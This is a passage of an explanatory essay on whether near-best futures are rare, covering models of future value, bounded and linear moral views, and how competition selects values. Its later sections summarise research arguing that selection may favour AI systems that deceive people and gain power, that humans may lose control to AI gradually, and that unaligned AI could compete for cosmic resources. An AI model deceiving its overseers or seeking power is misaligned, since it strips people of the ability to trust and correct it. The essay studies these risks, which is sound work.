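Multiplying the factors does not by itself make the target narrow. If a free and wealthy society reliably scored at least 0.8 on every factor, nearly all of its possible futures would be mostly great. The model therefore assumes much of what is in dispute, because easygoing liberals believe that wealth and freedom keep the scores high.

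Moorhouse and MacAskill's analogies don't settle how low the scores can go. They point out that personal wealth follows a distribution like the one their model produces, and that people who do well on every contributing factor, luck included, end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. But the distribution of wealth is weak evidence about the distribution of value. Their other example is a person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression. They think such a person's overall wellbeing may be closer to the median person's than to the luckiest person's. That is a large loss, but few people would say it leaves the life almost worthless, so the example fits factors that fall to a half better than factors that fall to zero.

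The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful. A society that reasons well about digital minds would probably reason better than most about population and space, and a cruel dictatorship might get all of them wrong. If five uniform factors are perfectly correlated, the mean of their product rises from 1/32 to 1/6, although no single factor has improved on average. MacAskill therefore suggests in his essay on what to do that actions which improve many factors at once, such as putting more responsible people in charge, may be especially valuable. If someone deliberately made the factors correlated, the benchmark would stay at 0.64, and about 20% of futures would be mostly great by that standard.

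The same arithmetic implies that it could be better for one person to make all the important decisions than for many people to share them, even if that person did somewhat worse on each decision on average. One ruler has some chance of getting everything right, but many separate decision-makers will almost certainly get something wrong. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing, but he points to the terrible record of centralised power and thinks the argument needs much more investigation before anyone acts on it.

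### Hundreds of factors

One reviewer of the series objected that the model implies too much. If there are hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. Work on improving the futures in which humanity survives could then be astronomically more important than work on ensuring its survival, which is a much stronger conclusion than MacAskill draws.

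Carl Shulman, who has written with Bostrom on the ethics of digital minds, made a related criticism under the summary. He argued that if value is that fragile, people who fix one factor will still get many others wrong, leaving the future an extreme failure. Raising its value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible is a tenfold improvement, but almost all the possible value is still lost. He thought there was more to gain by preventing a disruption, such as a capricious permanent dictatorship, in worlds where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would otherwise systematically lead people to good answers.

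MacAskill replied that the point depends on the number of factors, conceding it for a hundred but not for five. He suggested that the best opportunities might lie where there are few factors. People could also concentrate on worlds in which society has got every factor right except one. If there are five factors and four already score 1, raising the last from 0.5 to 1 doubles the value of the future and makes it the best possible. Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated could be the same thing as protecting a society that would otherwise have converged on good answers.

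MacAskill accepted Shulman's reasoning for cases where good outcomes are easy because people would come to hold the right views, but rejected it for cases where they are easy because the correct moral theory is undemanding. Claiming that more is at stake in the second kind of case requires comparing amounts of value between moral theories, and he thinks it would be a big mistake to assume that the gap between 0 and 1 is equally important on all of them.

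The scale also stops working when there are very many factors. With 100 factors, the mean is less than 10⁻³⁰ of a perfect score, yet it is about a tenth of the value of the 99.99th-percentile, or "best feasible", future. With 200 factors, the mean is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the value of that future, because almost all of the expected value comes from outcomes rarer than one in ten thousand, which the benchmark leaves out. The model makes sense for a handful of factors, but nobody has shown how many there are.

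### Futures worse than nothing

The same reviewer objected that every factor in the model is above zero, so their product can never be negative. But a civilisation could spread suffering wildlife across the galaxy, abuse digital minds or punish wrongdoers with extreme cruelty, and the result could be worse than extinction. If so, some efforts to improve the future, such as those that increase humanity's power, might do harm.

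Moorhouse told readers that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and did not think them very unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill also wrote in his introduction to the series that he expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. These reasons explain the omission but don't fix the model. Letting the factors fall below zero wouldn't fix it either, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one, so a society with two terrible failings would get a positive score.

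A simple repair is to keep the product for ordinary futures and add a separate chance of a terrible one. The five-factor model gives an expected value of only about 0.05. If a terrible future is as bad as the best feasible future is good, its value is −1, and a chance of a little under 5% would cancel that expected value. The expected value of survival is therefore very sensitive to risks that the model leaves out. This change does not make mostly-great futures more common, so the objection does not weaken the claim that the target is narrow.

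## Which theories of value make near-best futures rare

The product model yields a low expected value only if its factors can be very low, and the model itself is no evidence that they are. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore try a second approach that doesn't require listing possible mistakes. They sort moral views by how much value a given amount of resources could achieve, and ask whether many futures would come close to the best on each kind of view. They conclude that nearly all plausible views are fussy, meaning that few futures would come close.

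### Value in proportion to resources

Resources here are all the matter, energy, space and time a civilisation could ever use. On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value. The total view in population ethics is the standard example, since twice as many galaxies can hold twice as many happy lives. Only linear views are separable, meaning that each large parcel of space and time in the future adds its own amount of value whatever the others contain.

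A civilisation that starts from Earth could reach about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use. A common-sense utopia around one star would achieve far less. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars, so the score of 0.0001 in the earlier illustration should be closer to 10⁻²².

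On a linear view, a future's score is roughly the share of reachable resources people use, multiplied by the value they get from each unit as a fraction of the most it could produce. A large civilisation must therefore also use its resources well. One that used 70% of the reachable resources and got 70% of the possible value from each unit would score 0.49, just short of the 0.5 needed to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill slightly overstate the requirement when they say that almost all resources must go to almost exactly the best use, since using half of them perfectly would be enough, but the standard is still very demanding.

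This arithmetic also assumes that the best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile, is close to the physical optimum. That holds only if there is at least a one-in-10,000 chance that people will find the best use of resources and spread it across the reachable universe. If the chance is smaller, the best feasible future is less valuable and easier to come close to.

### Why the best uses might be far better than the rest

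Moorhouse and MacAskill think that getting even half of the possible value from each unit of resources is hard, because they expect value per unit to be fat-tailed. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme cases are much more common than in a bell curve, and a few of them can account for much of the total. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers all follow this pattern, and some health programmes do far more good per dollar than most others.

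The argument starts from separability, the idea that each part of the future counts independently of the rest. If that is right, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that lasts for epochs, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. (Some writers call it "hedonium", on the assumption that only happiness matters.) People could use the same resources in an astronomical number of other ways. If very few of those are even half as good, a society that is not looking for the best use will almost certainly settle on a much worse one.

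Some of the evidence comes from reports of extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the seconds before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both men were exaggerating. But their brains were very similar, and nobody knows what larger or differently built minds could feel.

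In a small survey for *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked 97 adults about the most intense and second most intense pleasures and pains they could remember. Over half said the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. They call this tentative support for their hypothesis that the strongest human pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. The usual 0-to-10 scales imply a ratio of only about ten.

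Many people in the survey rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, which suggests a fat tail. If someone remembered ten experiences spread evenly along a scale that starts at zero, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500. But people were probably using "twice as intense" loosely, because if intensity follows a power law, a common model of fat tails, so many doublings taken literally would imply a distribution with no finite average. The survey also covers only remembered human experiences and doesn't measure the resources needed to produce them, which matter on a linear view.

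The larger gap in the argument is between possible uses of resources and likely ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most possible uses, such as leaving matter as rock, have essentially no value. But people who want to be happy will not choose among them at random. If future people engineer their own minds to have wonderful experiences, they might get quite close to the best use just by pursuing their own interests. It would still be a coincidence if what they wanted for themselves produced the most value per unit of resources, especially if the best use is to create minds very unlike theirs.

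Moorhouse and MacAskill add that anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should have a fat-tailed expectation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use is twice as good as a typical one, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. On average, the best use is then about 102 times as good, but there is a 90% chance that a typical use gets half of the possible value. The argument therefore shows that most of the value at stake lies in cases where the target is narrow, but not how likely those cases are.

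A linear view might also stop being linear in practice. Total utilitarians might devote resources to the chance of producing infinite value, trying the most promising methods first, so that each further galaxy added less than the one before. They might do the same with acausal trade or bargains with beings who are simulating us. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave these ideas to later work, but they note that a future optimised for any of them would still be very unusual.

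### Views with a ceiling

Linear views can rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If the utopia scores 10⁻²², the gamble is almost 10¹⁷ times as valuable. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism, and it is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. On a bounded view, total value can approach a fixed amount but cannot exceed it.

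If a view puts an upper limit on value, near-best futures can be much easier to reach. If one well-run solar system achieves most of the value possible under that limit, a civilisation with 10²² star systems could waste nearly all its resources and still do as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few bounded views work like this, and they first ask what the limit applies to.

Suppose the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part anyone can observe, and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity could change the total only slightly, and over a small enough range a smooth curve is almost straight. For example, suppose a universe with x units of good has a value of x/(x + 1,000,000), the rest of the universe already contains a million units, and humanity can add at most one. Adding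 half a unit would then increase the value by 0.5000001 times as much as adding a whole unit. In practice the view is linear, and therefore fussy. This depends on there being a great deal of value elsewhere. If we are alone, a ceiling on the value of the universe is a ceiling on what humanity achieves.

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. If that ceiling is very high, value is again nearly proportional to resources. If it is low enough for a common-sense utopia to come close to it, the view can be easygoing about scale, but it can also favor a policy that gives the universe worse prospects. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain 0 or 10 units of good, and a human contribution of d units is worth d/(d + 10). A safe policy adds 10 units either way. A risky policy adds 21 units if the rest of the universe contains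 none, and 1 unit if it contains 10. The safe policy leaves the universe with 10 or 20 units, and the risky one leaves it with 11 or 21, with equal chances. The risky policy gives the universe better prospects, but its expected value on this view is 0.38 and the safe policy's is 0.50, which violates stochastic dominance.

### Adding up the good and the bad

A bounded view also has to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as suffering. One way, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call separate aggregation, applies a ceiling to the total goods and a floor to the total bads, then adds the results. The other way, joint aggregation, subtracts the bads from the goods first and applies the curve to the difference.

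The comparison is between a world with 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad and a world with 5 units of good and no bad. The table uses the curve x/(x + 1), which reaches half its upper limit at one unit, and applies the same curve to bads with the sign reversed.

| Method | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

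With separate aggregation, the value of the first world's ten units of good is already near the ceiling, so it can't make up for the bad, which falls on the steepest part of its own curve. This reversal depends on how quickly the curve flattens. If it took ten units to get halfway to the ceiling, the first world would rank higher on separate aggregation too, by 0.41 to 0.33.

The effect is extreme at a cosmic scale. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.8, and a star system full of bads scores −0.8. If a civilisation spreads to all 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads, its goods score almost exactly 1, the maximum, but its bads fill one star system and score −0.8. The total is 0.2, far below a mostly great future. The same share of the world's present wealth of $400 trillion would be about four millionths of a cent. (Moorhouse and MacAskill give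 a figure below a ten-millionth of a cent, which seems to be a slip.) If bads matter more than goods, or if their disvalue has no lower limit, an even smaller share is enough to prevent a mostly great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that these views are fussy because they require a future with essentially no bads.

This result depends largely on the civilisation's size. The curve x/(x + ¼) gives one star system a score of 0.8. On this curve, a very large civilisation stops being mostly great once its bads exceed about a quarter of a star system's worth, however many stars it has. But a society around one star could devote almost a tenth of its resources to bads and still score 0.5, and the common-sense utopia would keep nearly all of its 0.8 because it has very little suffering. Someone who holds this view could think that good futures are easy to reach if humanity stays in the solar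 system. The target is narrow only if humanity spreads widely, as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect.

That leaves joint aggregation with a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such a view is probably easygoing, since even a future with a significant share of bads could be mostly great. A person who holds it might also be easy to satisfy in a bargain. But they think the view is implausible, partly because of a problem they call scale-tipping. If N units of good cancel one unit of bad, a future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods is as good as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes it a mostly-great future. They find it strange that such a small change could matter so much.

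Anyone who accepts netting goods against bads must already accept part of this. Even on a linear view, adding a utopia to a future whose goods and bads exactly cancel out improves it by as much as creating the utopia in an empty universe. Scale-tipping seems worse because one utopia also covers most of the distance to the best future, but an easygoing person already believes that. The objection is therefore strongest for people who already doubt that goods can cancel bads.

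Very bad futures are a more serious problem. If disvalue has a floor and a world is already close to it, separate aggregation can justify adding any amount of suffering to gain a few more goods. Joint aggregation can justify a coin toss between vast extra suffering and just enough good to cancel the suffering already there. If disvalue has no floor, the view tends to favour extinction. If the worst feasible future scores −10,000, a risk of slightly under 1 in 10,000 of reaching it cancels the value of survival, even if every other future were the best feasible one. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow one exception, since extinction might leave our part of the universe to aliens who would be even more likely to create something terrible.

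### A ceiling that rewards variety

The main alternative to appear since the 2025 essays is Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft MacAskill wrote based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The view keeps a ceiling on value but makes good futures hard to reach for a different reason. The draft begins by comparing two worlds. In the first, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. In the second, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in the first. Most theories imply that the second world is better because its total and average wellbeing are higher, but MacAskill thinks it is worse.

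On the new view, all possible kinds of experience can be placed on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own spot and in the area nearby, and better experiences add more. The value at each spot has an upper limit, so extra copies of the same experience add less and less. The value of a world is the total its good experiences add across the map, minus a similar total for its bad ones.

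The draft includes a toy version with nine cells, in which a spot with intensity x has brightness x/(x + 1). A world full of copies of one kind of life can light at most six of the nine cells, because each life also shines on its neighbours, while a varied world can approach nine. In the full theory, each experience would reach only a tiny part of the map, and lighting nearly all of it would take trillions of trillions of kinds of life. But for small numbers, a second identical life adds almost as much as the first, and the theory gives nearly the same answers as the total view.

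The ceiling rules out fanaticism. If a guaranteed future has 80% of the highest possible value, no gamble with less than an 80% chance of success is better. But MacAskill, replying to readers in *The Saturation View*, says that if the view is right, eutopia "really is a very narrow target". A future of only joyful and highly diverse lives might still miss most of the value if all of them descended from human ways of living and none resembled the minds that AI systems or aliens might have. In the toy version, a future that lit three cells could achieve at most a third of the possible value.

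This is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, but it does not make value linear in the way Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument predicts, because their argument assumes that the ceiling applies to a single total. On this view, lives in a distant galaxy reduce the value of lives on Earth only if the two are very similar. The view also makes the problem of one part in 10²² less severe, even though it counts goods and bads separately, because one star system's worth of suffering would darken only a small part of the map.

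The view faces considerable objections. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once a world contains enough of some kind of suffering, adding more makes it almost no worse. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and MacAskill regards very bad worlds as the strongest argument against the view. If suffering does not saturate, fanaticism returns for bad outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replied that a person choosing a very long life would want many different wonderful moments in it, even though repeating the single best one would make each moment better. Some readers do not share the intuition that copies are worse, and he accepts that the view will probably not persuade them.

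Another reader pointed out that an infinite and sufficiently varied universe would already contain every possible kind of experience infinitely many times, so nothing anyone did could add a new one. The draft acknowledges this and proposes counting infinitely small improvements. Otherwise, extinction and the best feasible future would be equally good and could not serve as the two ends of a scale. But counting such improvements would make the relevant part of the curve so short that value would presumably be linear again.

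### Comparing views when nobody knows which is right

Someone unsure which of these views is correct needs a way to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a person who thinks three views are equally likely. The first sets no upper or lower limit on value, the second sets both, and the third sets only an upper limit.

| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
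| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging the rows gives the common-sense utopia a score of (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. A guarantee of that utopia would be slightly worse than a 54% chance of the best feasible future and a 46% chance of extinction.

The average depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each view. Multiplying a whole column by ten would describe the same view equally well but make it count ten times as much. Setting the gap between extinction and the best future at 1 for every view assumes that the gap is equally important on all of them, which MacAskill rejected in his reply to Shulman.

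Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options to show how much this matters. The safe option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table applies four methods to the scores above, counting eutopia as 1, extinction as 0 and dystopia as the worst feasible future. Figures are comparable only within a row.

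| What the views are assumed to agree on | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whatever each pair of views has in common | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the third view's −10,000 outweighs everything else. The second and third rows scale that view down until its worst future matters much less, and the ambitious option scores higher. The last row compares the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling both count every additional bad in full, so the worst future should be equally bad on both, which means multiplying the first column by 10,000. The two views with ceilings agree about every future better than extinction, so their columns stay as they are. The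 ambitious option then scores about ten times as much as the safe one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a statistical method that assumes the gap between an average outcome and one a standard deviation better is equally important on every view. With their assumptions about how likely various outcomes are, the safe option comes out only slightly ahead of the other.

They reject the methods in the first three rows because these depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. For someone who set the gap between extinction and the best future at 1, this would have cut the value of each happy life, on the view with no limits, to less than a billionth of what it had been. A discovery about galaxies should not make that view irrelevant to choices on Earth. On the two methods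 they find most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the view with no limits than on the others, so they conclude that fussy views should have the most influence over choices between good futures.

This conclusion faces several objections. In one, which they mention themselves, the views agree on how to share influence before anyone knows how large the universe is. Someone who cared about unlimited value would want the most influence in worlds where people could create far more of it than here, perhaps infinitely more, and would accept very little influence in ours.

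The method also reintroduces fanaticism. Suppose someone gives the linear view only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but the method makes the choice 10²² times as important on that view as on any other. The linear view would then determine nearly every decision. People who adopted a bounded view so that tiny chances of enormous value wouldn't determine their decisions may not accept a method that lets a tiny chance of the linear view being true do so.

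If the three views are equally likely, there is a two-in-three chance that a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8. Giving the linear view more influence may help people decide which possibility to act on, but it does not make the target more likely to be narrow.

### How strong is the case against easygoing views?

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the easygoing views as a narrow slice of the possible ones, and their classification does show that a view must meet several conditions at once to be easygoing. But the number of categories in a classification is little evidence about which one contains the true view, and the easygoing views best fit the common intuition about the coin toss.

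The fussy views have similar problems, which makes the objections to that slice less decisive. The total view, the main linear view, implies that a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus enough lives that are barely worth living. Forethought's draft lists this among four implications of the total view that MacAskill finds very unintuitive. Someone who rejects joint aggregation because a small change can change the verdict ought to find this at least as hard to accept. The problems on both sides are a reason to be unsure which view is right, but the case for a narrow target needs more than uncertainty.

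Moorhouse and MacAskill also briefly set aside views on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly. They consider these views less plausible and fussier than bounded ones, since they combine the fanaticism of linear views with most of the faults of bounded views. That may be right, but such views can be far less fussy than linear ones. Suppose value grows with the logarithm of the number of happy people. If each of 10²² star systems can hold a hundred billion people, the maximum is 10³³ people, and each factor of ten is worth 1/33 of the best future. A common-sense utopia scores 1/3, and a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way scores about 0.7, which is mostly great. A civilisation that fills every galaxy but supports only a thousandth of the possible population scores 0.91.

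Incomparable futures also complicate the claim that near-best futures are rare. Suppose someone thinks a quiet pastoral world is better than any gamble with less than a 30% chance of the best future and worse than any with more than a 70% chance, but cannot compare it with the gambles in between. That world is neither clearly mostly great nor clearly less than mostly great. If many futures are like this, few definitely reach the target, but it is also not true that most fall far short. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some incomplete rankings still allow a kind of measurement, and they leave open how much incompleteness would change their argument.

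## Whether competition leaves room for good values

If few futures come close to the best, a society whose values drift will reach one of them only if competition happens to favor the values that lead there, as natural selection happened to favor flight.

### How selection acts on values

Selection changes a society's values when three conditions hold. First, people differ in what they value. Second, those differences affect how fast they grow in number or wealth, or how likely they are to survive. Third, whoever later controls their wealth, such as a child, recruit or copy, tends to share their values. The group whose values help it grow faster then makes up a growing share of the population or holds a growing share of the wealth.

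A small difference in growth rates can leave one group with almost all the wealth if it lasts long enough. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and can each earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its return on holidays, beautiful buildings and care for people who cannot repay it, so its wealth grows at 4%. The second group owns 28% of the total after 100 years, 0.8% after 500 and 0.007% after 1,000.

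Nobody has taken anything from the second group, and after 500 years it is over 300 million times as rich as at the start, which also shows that growth like this cannot go on for long in a finite universe. Shares matter because they determine who gets what once growth stops. Unless value has a low ceiling, most of the attainable value then depends on the first group. Members of the first group may regret this as much as anyone, but if one of them starts spending as the second group does, that person's wealth joins the shrinking share.

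Farming may have spread in this way. It feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi writes that most people would probably not have chosen the change. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition takes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His definition leaves open whether such a future is good. Farming, for example, also made cities, science and medicine possible, though the people who lost their land to farmers could not have known that it would.

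Selection is weaker when heirs are less likely to keep the values of those they inherit from. In the example of the two groups, if half a percent of the first group's wealth passes each year to heirs who adopt the second group's outlook, the second group keeps slightly more than half of the total for ever. If more than about 1% passes over each year, the faster-growing outlook dies out. Children have always disagreed with their parents, which may help explain why values that slow growth have survived among humans. AI systems could pass on their values much more faithfully. Assadi points out that they need not age or die, that people could copy them exactly, and that people might be able to reset any system whose goals had drifted. He takes this as a reason to think that humanity could choose its future and keep to its choice. But if AI systems with different goals are already competing, exact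 copying also prevents the changes in values between generations that slow selection.

### Consciousness as an expense

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom applied this reasoning to minds that can redesign themselves. In one scenario, people whose minds run on computers gain a competitive advantage by replacing parts of their thinking with better specialised modules, until a highly productive economy contains nobody who is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but work all the time, because play and art no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes, by changing which traits succeed.

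This is hard to believe when people spend heavily on things that bring no economic return. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He gives two reasons not to assume that this freedom will last into the far future. First, people now live far above subsistence. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and the population may then increase until people are struggling to survive again. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any practice to remain advantageous long enough to displace its rivals everywhere. If invention slows down, advantageous practices will have more time to spread.

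*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, applies the argument to a time closer to the present. Companies and armies choose among AI systems, keep and copy the ones that help them win, and drop the others. Hendrycks expected this process to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, even if no developer wanted those traits. The argument does not depend on what AI systems want at the start. But companies and armies can also drop a system for deceiving them, so how strongly selection favours deception depends on how well they can detect it and how much they would lose by refusing to use deceptive systems.

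### What good values cost

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith tried to separate several problems that people tend to confuse. By goodness he meant things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak.

He thinks that once technology is advanced enough, biological humans will be worse than the alternatives at nearly every kind of work, and that people who expect a lasting market for human priests and poets have not faced this. But human values could still compete. When a parent hires a guard to protect a child, the parent supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the child is what the parent values. In the same way, AI systems could earn money and fight wars for people who can do neither, and give them the proceeds to spend.

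*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that this arrangement would last, even if no AI is hostile. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. That reason disappears as AI systems replace people in all three, and voting and consumer choice may lose their force. A government that gets its revenue and its soldiers from machines has less need to please its citizens. People could lose control of their societies through many individually sensible decisions.

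One difficulty is that it may be technically harder to direct an AI at what is good than at something easy to measure, such as clicks. Anyone who insists on the good then faces an "alignment tax", meaning extra work or a weaker system. Better research could reduce this tax, perhaps to nothing.

Carlsmith's second kind of tax would remain even then, because it comes from the content of the values. Someone who refuses to lie gives up whatever they could have gained by lying, however well their AI carries out the refusal. Carlsmith thinks this tax is the cleanest way to express the worry, common among readers of work like *Gradual Disempowerment*, that something would still be wrong after researchers had solved alignment.

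### Contests that leave everyone worse off

Some competition harms all the competitors. For example, two hostile countries may build larger and larger arsenals, although both would prefer to keep small ones and save the money. In a scenario known as burning the cosmic commons, civilisations race to settle the universe and waste vast resources on speed, although all would prefer to go more slowly.

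Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases, because every party has something to gain from an agreement and nobody wants the waste for its own sake. Better technology may also make agreements easier to reach and enforce. The possibilities Assadi lists include reliable lie detectors, money held in escrow that a country loses if it breaks a treaty, and robots that rivals build together to enforce their agreements.

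Such devices would have to work between parties who want to cheat. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, a competition to write innocent-looking computer programs that misbehave, asked entrants to subvert a nuclear inspection. The program was supposed to compare an object with a reference measurement and report only whether it was a warhead. The winning entry gave a false positive for an object containing very little fissile material, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi cites the contest to challenge the assumption that rivals could trust a machine they designed together. He also doubts the common claim that advanced AI systems could prove their good faith by showing one another their code, because if they resemble today's systems, their code may be as hard for them to read as our brains are for us.

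### Copying the winner's strategy

Coordination may not solve the problems of competition when the winners like the result. To explain when this happens, Carlsmith uses an idea from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If AI systems that do not share human aims control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%, humans might hope that 99% of the universe will go to things they like. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, had argued for this by dividing the humans into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence. By symmetry, no group should expect to do worse than the AI.

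The assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. In Carlsmith's example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser does everything the maximiser does until the very end, when the maximiser makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happy minds. If the assumption holds, good values need not lose influence as the second group's did, because that group could have postponed its holidays.

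Carlsmith gives several ways the assumption could fail:

- Good agents may refuse to lie or steal.
- The winning strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which a good agent counts as a loss even if it works.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, whom a rival can ignore or threaten.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- An agent that doesn't stop to reflect may move faster.

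Many people who worry about tyranny take comfort from the success of liberal societies, but Carlsmith replies that about a century of evidence covers only a few of the possible political systems.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Christiano's post, raised a different problem, which is that people make mistakes about their own interests. An AI that defers to its user will respect those mistakes, while an unaligned AI has no such handicap. Some of these people could steal a good strategy only if they understood it. Christiano replied that an AI could defer to people by following what they would want on reflection, rather than their narrowest wishes. But he shared part of the worry, and was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

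Taylor's symmetry argument also assumes that the parties are dividing a fixed total. A party that can destroy value may gain influence by threatening to do so, and the threat is more credible if that party has little to lose. A good agent could make the same threat only if it were prepared to carry it out.

Carlsmith admits that his choice of rival makes his task easier. A bad agent can also have scruples, or weak dependants to protect. Nobody should expect a set of values to match or beat every possible competitor, and the dangerous competitors may not arise.

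### Values that want only growth

Carlsmith worries most about rivals that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls them locusts, though he came to regret the word. Suppose a fleet could reach the next galaxy slightly sooner by burning the whole of its current one as fuel. A paperclip maximiser would agree to a treaty against this, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. Locusts want the burning itself, so no offer would get them to sign. If the extra speed is decisive, anyone who hopes to do something worthwhile with galaxies will lose to them.

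Nobody understands the physics well enough to know whether the speed is decisive. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence will have the advantage in space, because distances are huge and whoever reaches a star first can protect it with a small fraction of its resources. On that view, leaving locusts alone would reduce the expected value of the future by about 20%. The figure implies that locusts take roughly everything when defence fails and nothing when it holds, and both are simplifications. The most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they cannot dodge, and owners who have to do without them sacrifice a lot for safety.

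The same commenter put the chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay at around 40%, based on what well-informed people had said. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread and destroy whatever it reached. If triggering it is possible, an agent with very few resources could ruin everyone else's future, however well the others were defended against invasion.

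The usual answer to locusts is to prevent them from arising or stop them from growing. Carlsmith notes that this could mean limiting reproduction, space settlement, military power and technical progress. A power strong enough to do all this might become totalitarian or incompetent, and it might freeze society's values along with its competition. He still concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least from locusts.

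### Whether competition would ever stop

To matter for the long-term future, a constraint of this kind has to last. Many writers on the far future expect competition to stop shaping values at some point, because capable agents will be able to pass on their goals intact to their successors. They expect whoever holds power after that to keep the same values forever.

Agents who care less about whether their successors share their goals can skip the effort of checking. They can try bolder designs, send copies of themselves to places where they cannot supervise them, and learn things that might change their minds. Historically, many countries' colonies broke away, and some of those colonies became very influential. But an agent whose successors are nothing like it has not spread its values, so there is also pressure to preserve them. The most successful agents may be those that preserve their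 values fairly well but not perfectly, which leaves enough variation for selection to continue. This could happen even under a world government, because its departments and factions could still compete for influence.

Assadi identifies three conditions under which people could escape competitive pressure. A world government could forbid practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Separate powers could agree to restrain themselves, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s, when they limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and policed the system themselves. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each group could live as it liked. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then

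P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

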